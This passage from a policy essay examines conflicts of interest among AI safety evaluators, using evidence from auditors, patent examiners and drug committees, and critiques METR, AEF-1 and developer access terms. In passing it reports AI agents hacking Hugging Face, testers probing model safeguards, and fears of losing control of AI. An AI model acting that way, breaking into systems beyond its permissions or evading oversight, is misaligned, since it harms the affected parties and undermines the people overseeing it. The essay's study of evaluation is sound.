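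Towards the end, the engineers also measured some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%, and the plants under them also polluted less.

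Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Gujarat already had safeguards much like those American states are now adopting. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's licence for inaccurate reports. California's AB 1405 relies on a similar threat, removal from a register. In Gujarat the threat achieved little while nobody checked the auditors' readings. Supporters of the Illinois law have more reason to worry, because it lets developers choose, pay and replace their auditors.

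Low fees were another warning sign. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably inventing readings. An outsider could likewise compare the fee for an AI audit with the cost of the work to judge whether the audit was serious.

The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, since every plant in the treated group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

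The method is also harder to apply to AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. If one team reports that a model solved six of twenty hacking tasks and a second team reports fourteen, the first team may have been lenient or worse at prompting. The result is much more relevant to private evaluators than to CAISI's staff, because developers don't control government testers' salaries.

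### Hopes of a future job

Government testers may still hope that a developer will hire them. The best evidence on such hopes comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications, often for much higher pay. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions but rarely check them closely.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who handled them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of about 8 to 12 percentage points. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so the examiners couldn't simply have picked the easy ones. Other inventors cited the resulting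 patents 21–27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

The examiners also granted 6.2–11% more patents to firms that never hired them but were in the same postal district as their eventual employer, presumably because they would have been glad to work for those firms too. They favoured their later employers most in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

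The American ethics rules restrict a job-seeker only once she contacts an employer or fails to reject its approach. Many of the examiners may never have discussed a job with the neighbouring firms, so such a rule would have missed at least some of the leniency. A tester who is willing to work for any developer might be lenient with all of them, and comparing her reports on different companies would not reveal it.

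Credit-rating analysts judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and some later take jobs at companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before they moved, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers but not to the other companies they rated. The inflation was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

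Since 2010, American law has required rating agencies to disclose such moves and review the departing analyst's earlier work. A testing centre could do the same. If Ben returned to his old developer, a colleague could reread his reports on it and its competitors, and repeat any test that looked doubtful. This would be less burdensome than a cooling-off period and would not deter recruits much, but the review would come too late for a model already on sale.

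### When a future job makes people stricter

A future employer may also want someone who is good at the work. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, studied analysts who rated bundles of loans and other debts. Investment banks that sold such products were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate as their chances of a bank job rose.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) show a similar pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms, and overall the results of those who did differed little from those of the other lawyers.

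But the lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher while they worked at the SEC. Compared with the cases of lawyers who left for a firm at the median for this kind of work, the cases of those who left for a firm at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages. They were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include SEC charges against the chief executive. These lawyers may have been trying to impress future employers, or they may just have been better lawyers.

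The study covers only cases in which the SEC had already filed civil charges, a serious gap that its authors acknowledge. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have done so more safely by recommending no charges, and the SEC doesn't release data on the cases it drops. Anna's leniency would be invisible too, because it consisted of not doing the week of testing. Cox and Thomas (2019) say in *Revolving Elites* that the research on whether the revolving door has weakened the SEC is inconclusive.

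The patent and SEC results are compatible if people try to show future employers what those employers value. A law firm gains directly when an examiner grants its client a patent. A firm that defends companies against the SEC may care more about whether a recruit knows how to win such cases. None of the lawyers in the SEC study joined a firm they had faced in one of these cases.

AI testers are in both positions at once. A developer would not want a report saying its model can help attack a power grid, but it also employs people to find that kind of fault. A tester who wanted a job there could impress the company by finding a clever way round its safeguards and then please it by calling the flaw minor. If the hope of a job affects testers this way, a centre should worry more about who writes the conclusions than about who looks for faults.

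The evidence doesn't clearly support stopping testers from moving to developers, either. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that cooling-off periods could deter talented people from joining the patent office. They add that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder, even if it biases them.

### Financial ties to a company and its competitors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. Many of these experts have consulted for the drug's maker or a competitor, or own shares in either company. They have to declare these ties, so researchers can compare them with the votes.

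Peter Lurie of the consumer group Public Citizen and his colleagues studied 221 meetings of FDA drug advisory committees held from 2001 to 2004. Lenzer reports in *Conflicts of interest are common at FDA* that 28% of the committee members and voting consultants had a conflict. Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) puts the effect of ties on votes at a relative risk of 1.1. This means roughly that if 50 out of 100 people without ties would vote for a drug, about 55 out of 100 with ties would. Lurie and his colleagues wrote that nobody would tolerate that much bias in a jury.

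Even so, excluding every member with a conflict would not have changed the majority in any of the meetings studied. A small bias may not affect a committee's decision, because one member rarely decides the vote. It may affect the result at a testing centre, where a single engineer may decide when to stop testing. This supports using mixed teams, provided that the members form their views separately.

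Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, examined the votes of 1,379 committee members. According to a press release from the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), which publishes the journal, members with ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote for the drug than members with no ties, but members with ties to both the maker and its competitors voted much like those with none.

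One explanation is that ties to several companies cancel out. Another is that companies compete to hire the leading specialists, who don't depend much on any one of them. If either is right, an engineer who has worked for both A and B may be a safer choice to test A's model than one who has worked only for A, although a simple count of ties would make her look worse. The finding is less relevant to Ben, whose only tie is to a rival.

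In AI, however, ties to every company would pose a risk. An evaluator who owned shares in all the leading developers would have little reason to favour one of them, but she might gain from lenient evaluations in general, because an alarming report could lead to strict regulation of the whole industry.

Both drug studies are observational, so they can't prove that ties caused the votes. A company may pay a doctor to consult because she already thinks highly of its drug. The studies may also understate the problem, since some members may not have declared all their ties, and the FDA's screening may have removed people with the worst conflicts before they could vote.

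These studies also cover ties that members still had or had recently given up. The FDA declarations in Lurie's study covered ties going back about a year. The studies are therefore relevant to Dana while she owns $2 million in A's shares, but they don't show how she would behave three years after selling them.

### People who came from industry

The dispute over AI testers centres on former company staff, but there is very little evidence about people like them. Most studies of the revolving door look at people who leave government, partly because researchers can check for inflated results just before they leave.

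deHaan and colleagues did examine SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms. They knew the earlier careers behind only 195 of 666 lawyer-cases, each of which is one lawyer's work on one case. In 141 of these the lawyer had come from a law firm, and in the other 54 from elsewhere, such as straight from law school. The two groups' results did not differ systematically, even when the lawyers had come from firms that often defended clients against the SEC.

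This is mildly reassuring for supporters of admission. If working in an industry made people permanently sympathetic to it, former defence lawyers should have gone easier on defendants in general, and they apparently didn't. But with a comparison group of only 54, a modest effect could have gone undetected. The lawyers in the sample also had more experience at the SEC and were more likely to have attended an Ivy League university than those whose careers the researchers couldn't trace.

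The study also didn't measure how lawyers treated their own former firms. It is therefore weak evidence against a bar on all evaluation work, and hardly any evidence on whether Dana should test A's model. A lawyer's attachment to a former client is also probably weaker than an engineer's attachment to a model she helped build.

In the same study, damages were lower for clients whose law firms had hired more former SEC lawyers, although the SEC was no less likely to refer their cases for prosecution or to charge the chief executive. The SEC's staff may have been kinder to old colleagues, or the former SEC lawyers may have known how to negotiate with the agency.

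If friendship explains it, a testing centre should also think about colleagues who have left. Suppose a tester moves from CAISI to developer B and stays friends with her old colleagues, who then test B's next model. Barring former company staff would not help, because the friendship began inside the centre. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that, among lobbyists, past relationships typically influence behaviour more than future jobs do.

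### Whether disclosure helps

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment on disclosure in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins after a brief look from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it more closely. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was accurate, and others were paid more if it was high.

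When guessers learned that their adviser wanted a high guess, they discounted the advice, but not by enough. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed also exaggerated more than those whose conflict stayed hidden, perhaps because they expected the discount or felt that a guesser who had been warned could look after herself. The guessers ended up worse off with disclosure than without it.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2011 the same three researchers again found that disclosure had harmful effects. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported in 2013 that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved.

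That last result is the most useful for a testing centre. If Anna has to publish her shareholding next to her report, she may sell the shares before she starts, which helps far more than leaving readers to guess how much to adjust her score. Disclosure can't work this way for a past job, since Dana can't undo her years at A.

Disclosure would probably backfire less among AI testers than it did in the coin experiments. The advisers in those experiments were strangers who gave quick advice with little at stake, while a tester has a professional reputation and colleagues who can read her transcripts. But disclosure doesn't eliminate bias among professionals. The drug committee members had told the FDA about their ties, and those ties still correlated with their votes.

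Testers may not mind disclosing more about their finances. Public Citizen's *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* describes an FDA survey of its committee members that covered six financial categories. In each category, more than three-quarters approved of disclosing more than the agency then did. These members had already agreed to serve under disclosure rules, so others might have been less willing.

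Publishing evaluators' findings may matter as much as publishing their ties to companies. Columbia Business School's *Inflated private ratings are masking credit risk, Columbia study says* reports that researchers found private credit ratings, which are not available to the general public, to be more inflated and less accurate than public ones. Secrecy may not be the cause, because companies with something to hide may be more likely to ask for a private rating. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about CAISI's unpublished assessments, whether or not the people who write them have ties to AI companies.

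### Why nobody has studied AI evaluators directly

To repeat the drug committee studies with AI evaluations, a researcher would need to know who carried out each evaluation and what ties they had. Published reports rarely include this information. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and others by outside evaluators. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

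Reports were even less informative about how evaluators were selected and paid. Staufer and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on this, and the average was 0.15. Only three reports scored above zero, all by developers describing their own models. The sampled reports by METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI all scored zero. The scores measure how much a report disclosed, not how independent its authors were, and some evaluators publish information about conflicts elsewhere.

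OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models come closest to direct evidence, but they involved only two companies, and no neutral team ran the same tests for comparison.

There is no direct evidence, so both sides have to argue from other professions, where the work differs from AI testing. Other people can see and challenge a patent examiner's decision if it is too generous, but they can rarely do the same when an AI tester stops early. Leniency would therefore be easier to get away with in AI testing than in most of the jobs that researchers have studied. On the other hand, AI testers may be less inclined to be lenient, because many of them chose the work out of worry about dangerous models, which was presumably not why most patent examiners joined the patent office.

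### A study that could settle the question

Comparing reports on the same model from testers with and without ties to its developer would not be enough by itself to show whether ties make testers lenient. If former employees of company A reported that its model solved eleven tasks and other testers reported nine, the former employees might still have been lenient, because they might have found thirteen without their loyalty to A.

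The experiment would have to separate bias from skill by sometimes hiding whose model it was. A tester can't favour her old employer if she doesn't know that it built the model, but she keeps all her skill. Each tester would test two models from A that were about equally capable, one with A's name on it and the other without. The researchers would decide at random which model carried the name. The average number of tasks solved might look like this:

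| Testers | A's name hidden | A's name shown |
|---|---|---|
| Former A staff | 13 | 11 |
| People without ties | 9 | 9 |

In this invented example, A's former staff score two tasks lower when they know the model is A's, which is the bias. Their experience adds four tasks, so they still find more than the others do when they know whose model it is. A centre with these results should let former A staff test A's model, ideally without telling them it is A's. If their score instead fell from thirteen to seven when they saw the name, the centre should keep them off A's models but could still use them on other companies' models.

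The experiment should also include models from A's rivals, to see whether A's former staff are harsher when they know a competitor built the model. A high count of solved tasks could then reflect bias rather than skill, so a separate team would need to score every transcript without knowing who ran the test or whose model it was.

Hiding the developer would be difficult because testers can often find out who made a model by asking it, and someone who worked on a model for years may recognise its style. The researchers could filter out the developer's name and ask testers afterwards to guess who built the model. If most of A's former staff guessed correctly, the comparison would be invalid.

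The study might also have too few testers to detect a bias. Suppose the difference between a tester's two results typically varies by three tasks from person to person. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of two tasks, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 36 former A staff and 36 people without ties. To detect a bias of one task, it would need about 140 in each group. All the government institutes together probably have fewer former employees of any single developer than that.

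The researchers could pool former staff of several developers and have each person evaluate models from their old company. They could also ask each person to test more models. If all testers were biased to a similar degree, giving each of them four pairs of models might reduce the number of testers needed in each group from 36 to about nine. But each tester would then have to carry out eight evaluations. At a week per evaluation, the 18 testers would need 144 working weeks, which a centre of CAISI's size could hardly spare.

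A cheaper version would test only how people score results. Researchers could take 100 transcripts with ambiguous outcomes, remove anything identifying the model, and attach developers' names at random. Readers would have to agree beforehand that some names might be false. If former A staff called 30 of 50 transcripts dangerous under a rival's name but only 20 of 50 under A's, that would be good evidence of bias. Each reader might need only a day or two. The study could detect Ben's kind of error but not Anna's, because people reading finished transcripts don't decide when to stop testing.

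People may also behave better when they know that researchers are watching. The Gujarat engineers avoided much of this problem by checking real audits without warning. A testing centre could do the same by picking 20% of its real evaluations at random and having a second team repeat them without seeing the first team's results. A centre that carried out 40 evaluations a year would get eight comparisons, so it would need several years to learn much about how ties affect results. It would have to record every tester's ties from the start, because people forget old share sales and job offers, and some testers would by then be working for the developers.

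## What independence requires of private evaluators

A government that can't hire enough testers can rely partly on private ones. In 2026 private evaluators investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, analysed weeks of Anthropic's internal data, and published their findings, while CAISI was withholding its own. For now, private evaluators mostly follow rules they wrote themselves, because Illinois will not require audits until 2028 and California will not register auditors until 2029.

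The best-known rules come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations with a checklist that evaluators can attach to their reports. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. More than 100 people signed the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside developers. METR has its own policy of reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest.

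Three projects in 2026 tested these rules. In August METR reported on how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. In early November it published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic was speeding up its AI development. The same month, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so a harsh report can't cost it a fee. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it refuses any made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. However, it accepts free tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of their models. METR needs some of these to test models, but it also uses them for its own research and engineering, so losing them would set back that work. If each report stated the tokens' monetary value, readers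 could judge how much METR stood to lose.

Donors can have stakes in AI companies too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 allows those stakes to stay undisclosed. METR, for example, thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn has also called for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, so it is hard to predict whether his money would bias an evaluator for or against Anthropic, if it had any effect.

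METR's rule on employees does not cover investors like Tallinn. As worded on METR's website, the rule does not mention former employees either, and Anthropic's stock-market listing will soon let many of them sell their shares.

METR gets some of its money from governments, including funding from UK AISI and a contract to advise the EU AI Office. This makes METR less dependent on people who got rich from AI. But a British minister who cited METR as an outside opinion on UK AISI's work ought to mention that UK AISI helps fund METR.

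Donations probably wouldn't cover yearly audits of every large developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, as always, was money and that evaluators needed a viable business model. The Forum's letter lets developers pay evaluators as long as no payment depends on the findings. But a flat fee does little to protect an evaluator's independence if the developer can hire somebody else next year. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were in roughly that position before the experiment there.

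Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If six companies each contributed $5 million a year, the fund would have $30 million a year, three times CAISI's budget. An evaluator that upset one company could still be paid from the fund for its next job.

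However, all six might prefer lenient assessments, and the Frontier Model Forum represents developers, so the fund would be safer if people with no stake in any of the six managed it. Those people would also need to choose the evaluators, because the Gujarat experiment doesn't show that changing how evaluators are paid would work on its own.

### Who owns the evaluator

Under AEF-1, a company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator testing its system. Bak-Coleman points out that this rule doesn't bar control by a competitor. Anthropic could control a firm that evaluates OpenAI's models, and the firm would only have to disclose Anthropic's shares.

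Goodfire comes closest to this situation. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But if Anthropic still has its stake, one of Goodfire's owners could gain from a damaging report on OpenAI. Investors also tend to hear how a company's work is going, and Goodfire's work will now include assessing OpenAI from the inside.

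OpenAI presumably knew about the investment, since Goodfire had announced it. An unduly harsh report or a leak to Anthropic would harm OpenAI itself, so its consent is some reassurance. Its consent would be no reassurance if OpenAI owned shares in Goodfire, because the risk would then be a lenient report, which would harm the public.

The Forum's letter is stricter than AEF-1. It would rule out embedded evaluators that frontier developers own or govern, and the plural "developers" seems to include competitors of the company being evaluated. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would probably still be allowed, since holding some of a company's shares doesn't necessarily mean owning or governing it.

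Bak-Coleman cites a compromise from medicine. The two main American heart associations treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. A member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, Goodfire could help look for flaws in OpenAI's models while the other three assessors decided how serious the flaws were.

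The letter would also bar evaluators from having other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, which Anthropic announced as an embedded evaluator in September, would have trouble meeting this condition. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff on the model. A report that discouraged customers from using Claude could cost Accenture money. AEF-1's rule on control would not cover this conflict, because Anthropic doesn't control Accenture.

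### Who picks the evaluator and its people

In all three projects, the developer chose the evaluators or had to give them access. This can distort the results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten qualified organisations, differing only in skill and habits, would test a model on the same twenty hacking tasks and report 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 solved. The average is ten, but if the developer hires the three that tend to report the fewest, the average it publishes is seven. Checking each organisation for conflicts of interest would not reveal the problem.

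The Forum wants developers to embed several organisations with different views and to let them say where they disagree. OpenAI chose four, which is better in this respect than choosing one. But a developer that picks all its evaluators can still pick four that think alike, and the four may also have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member, Rajiv Dattani, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce.

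A fund or a government could draw up a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to a developer at random. The developer could be allowed to reject one name without giving a reason, much as lawyers in American courts can reject some jurors. It could then avoid an evaluator it had fallen out with, but it could not keep rejecting names until it got the most lenient one.

Once an evaluator works inside a developer, the developer will also want a say over which people the evaluator sends. The developer has good reasons to refuse someone who has leaked secrets or is about to join a competitor. But suppose the evaluator wants to send Elena, who resigned from company A in protest, to examine A's models. If A objects, the evaluator can't easily tell whether A thinks she is biased, which is a fair concern, or is afraid of how much she knows.

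A developer's veto over staff would be less of a threat to independence if the contract listed the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a breach of confidentiality, and required the developer to give its reason in writing. The evaluator could also publish the number of people the developer had refused. One refusal in twenty might well be about security, but six in twenty would suggest that the developer was choosing who evaluated its models.

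### Recent jobs, job offers and relatives

A question on AEF-1's checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the evaluated developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer days before the evaluation, or who will start there a month after it, can therefore answer no.

In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR accurately answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its report, which is how Bak-Coleman, who considers the question a glaring loophole, learned about them.

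Disclosure was consistent with METR's policy but was a weak remedy. A CAISI employee negotiating with Anthropic would have needed a waiver to work on the assessment, and California's law will forbid registered auditors' staff from holding such talks during an audit. METR could have required the evaluator to choose between the talks and the project. METR might have lost someone with rare knowledge, but it would have avoided giving readers an obvious reason to distrust an important report.

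The findings don't show whether the talks mattered. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The estimate was alarming to anyone worried about losing control of AI, but it may also have given investors a reason to buy Anthropic's shares, which began trading two weeks later. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic could therefore have had a motive to push the estimate in either direction.

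METR's estimate of the acceleration in AI R&D also left room for bias. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which is some evidence that they did not simply find what they already believed.

Bak-Coleman gives two more examples of ties that the checklist missed:

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI. His old job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. He seems to have left OpenAI less than a year earlier, so a federal employee in his position would probably have needed permission to do the work.
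- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to the company's own safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

Scientific journals routinely ask about past interests. PNAS, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could close most of this gap by adding two questions, one about jobs and consulting in recent years and one about any talks about future jobs.

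In the Forum's defence, AEF-1 also has a general rule requiring evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A conscientious evaluator would mention job talks under that rule without a specific prompt, as METR did. But organisations use checklists because even conscientious people forget things, and one checklist omitted Cunningham's old job. Bak-Coleman is less convincing when he complains that AEF-1 runs to 19 pages while medical journal editors manage with about one. Evaluators need terms for access to a company and for publishing what they find there, which journal authors usually don't.

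After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. He answered them with a criticism of the standard, published on 3 December.

He also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about ties through family and friends. The standard deals with shares that a spouse or dependant owns directly. In his invented example, an employee of an AI company gives his shares in it to his sister and leaves to found an evaluator. His sister still works at the company. Their father has invested in it, and his charity funds the evaluator. No specific question in the checklist covers any of these ties.

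A lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of the OpenAI foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended, but this is a good answer only if he and OpenAI had not started discussing the seat before then. METR published its report on 26 August, and people often discuss a board seat for weeks before they accept it. If the talks began in August, his tie to OpenAI may already have existed while the investigators were at work. METR could settle this by publishing the date when the couple first knew about the offer.

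No evidence has emerged that the marriage affected the report. But METR's own test depends on the trust of a reasonable outsider, and many outsiders would want to know that date.

### What the evaluator gets to see

Independence is of little use if an evaluator sees only what the developer wants to show. Outside evaluators typically get little time and limited access to models and technical information. The Forum wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

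The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of this. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would let investigators run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

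Six days is too short for most of that. A quick investigation is still useful because the public learns the basic facts sooner, and METR called its report brief in the title. But a developer could take credit for an independent investigation after allowing only a short one.

Anthropic gave METR more access before the November assessment. It supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, let METR interview employees and shared test scores for unreleased models. METR called the access unprecedented. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the evaluators had "complete independence" to draw their own conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

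*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale that would help readers tell such projects apart. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The Hugging Face investigation would presumably sit at or below the bottom of this scale. If every report included its level, a minister would quickly see that an investigation based on six days in an office had not ruled out deception by the company.

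Interviews depend on staff who are willing to talk. After OpenAI's disputed firing of Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good reason to fire the two, the firings might lead its remaining employees to say less to METR. The Forum wants evaluators to be able to speak to staff candidly and one on one. These interviews would work better if the developer promised in writing not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions.

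Long access also has a drawback, because people who share an office for months become friends. Bak-Coleman thinks the idea of embedded evaluators comes from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The government employs those inspectors, decides where they work, and normally moves them to another site after seven years at most. Embedded evaluators at AI companies have no such rule. Seven years would be far too long in AI, but an organisation could send new people every six months and keep one from the old team to explain how things work.

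### Who controls the report

Both OpenAI and Anthropic removed material from METR's reports before publication. In August, METR was able to state that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR thus told readers how much the redactions mattered, even though they couldn't see the missing passages.

In the November report, however, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk, according to METR. These included its analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish conceded, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up, which would add to the risks METR was worried about.

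The second reason is serious. If METR had found a method that doubles the pace of AI research, publishing it could do more harm than leaving a gap in a report. But the same redaction would also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which reason was behind any particular cut.

The Forum's letter would not have prevented these redactions, because it lets companies withhold material for a limited list of purposes, including protecting intellectual property and public safety. Anthropic's reasons fit both. A developer could therefore follow the letter and still hide the most important evidence. But the letter also gives evaluators full editorial control over their conclusions, and Anthropic apparently respected that, since METR published an unwelcome finding and disclosed that evidence was missing.

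McCandlish also announced that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own report on the pace of its progress. The company would then have decided which internal facts appeared in the outside assessment and which appeared in its own report.

A second evaluator could reduce the problem. Transluce, for example, could read METR's full text under a confidentiality agreement and publish one paragraph on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. It would be even simpler for governments to read the full report themselves, since they already keep secrets. The European Commission could probably insist on this because it has the power to demand information from developers, but CAISI would need Anthropic to agree.

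### Whether a critic is invited back

An evaluator that depends on voluntary access has to consider whether it will be invited back. If it has a 90% chance of being invited back after each assessment, it can expect nine more on average. If a harsh report cuts its next chance to 50%, and later chances return to 90%, it can expect only five. METR would lose no fee by upsetting a developer, but its staff joined to study the most advanced models, so losing four chances to do so would still be a penalty.

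Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure. A checklist can record who owns shares but not who fears losing access, and that fear can influence evaluators even if the company never threatens them. The Forum's letter, written nine months after AEF-1, addresses retaliation by calling for reasonable protection against vengeful lawsuits and for funding that continues even when an evaluator's findings are unflattering. It does not require companies to give the evaluator access again.

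METR does not seem afraid to criticize Anthropic, even though it needs the company's cooperation. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who was not on the assessment team, wrote publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic's leaders were calling for a slower pace at the time, so they may not have minded much. A finding that damaged Anthropic's sales would be a better test of METR's independence.

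Longer contracts would help most. If a developer had to admit the same evaluator for three years, the evaluator could not lose its second year of work over an unfavourable report in the first. The contract could let the developer end the arrangement early for a security breach if it published the reason. Over three years, the evaluator's staff might grow too friendly with the developer's, which is another argument for rotating staff within the same organisation.

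### The White House Accord

The Accord that Trump presented to AI executives on 29 September is the American government's main statement on private evaluators. The executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. According to NPR, it includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the companies' safety practices.

The clause matters because it commits companies that had not previously promised to admit outsiders. But it is very loose, because the word "or" lets a company choose an audit of its own procedures over a test of its model. CNBC reports that questions about funding, access and reporting remained unanswered. A company could plausibly claim to have kept its promise by hiring a consulting firm that also sells the company's products, giving the firm six days to do the work and publishing half of the firm's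 report.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. That could happen here if a model helped someone shut down a hospital and its developer pointed to a favourable report by an "independent" evaluator, while the White House pointed to the Accord.

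### Why a government might still rely on them

Private evaluators have advantages that CAISI lacks. METR has raised more money than CAISI gets and can pay much higher salaries. Developers have let it see internal data that no American law requires them to show the government. The White House doesn't decide what METR publishes or who runs it.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, says third-party assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods, and supply expertise the company lacks. Governments can use all three. If CAISI and METR separately found that a model solved about fourteen of twenty hacking tasks, officials could be fairly confident that neither had stopped testing too early.

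The EU has begun to consider whom it would trust with such work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence that these evaluators need. Governments without rules of their own could start by asking for documents before they rely on a report:

| What to ask for | What it could reveal |
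|---|---|
| The evaluator's main donors and clients, and the value of any free tokens | Whether a developer or its investors could hurt the evaluator by withdrawing support |
| Its owners and its other business with AI companies | A stake such as Anthropic's in Goodfire, or sales that depend on the model |
| The names of evaluators and staff the developer turned down | Whether the developer picked lenient examiners |
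| Each team member's past jobs, shares, job talks and close relatives' ties, with dates | Conflicts that a question about current employment misses |
| The access agreement and a list of refused requests | Whether the evaluator could have found a serious problem |
| The report without redactions | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions |
| The terms for renewing or ending the contract | How much a harsh report could cost the evaluator |

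The evaluators could hand over most of this without the developer's permission. METR already publishes some of it. But a confidentiality agreement may cover the access agreement and the full report, so the developer would have to agree before the assessment starts to let the evaluators share them.

Even a perfect set of documents would not show that an evaluation was sound, because an evaluator with no ties to AI companies can still report a wrong result in good faith. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively.

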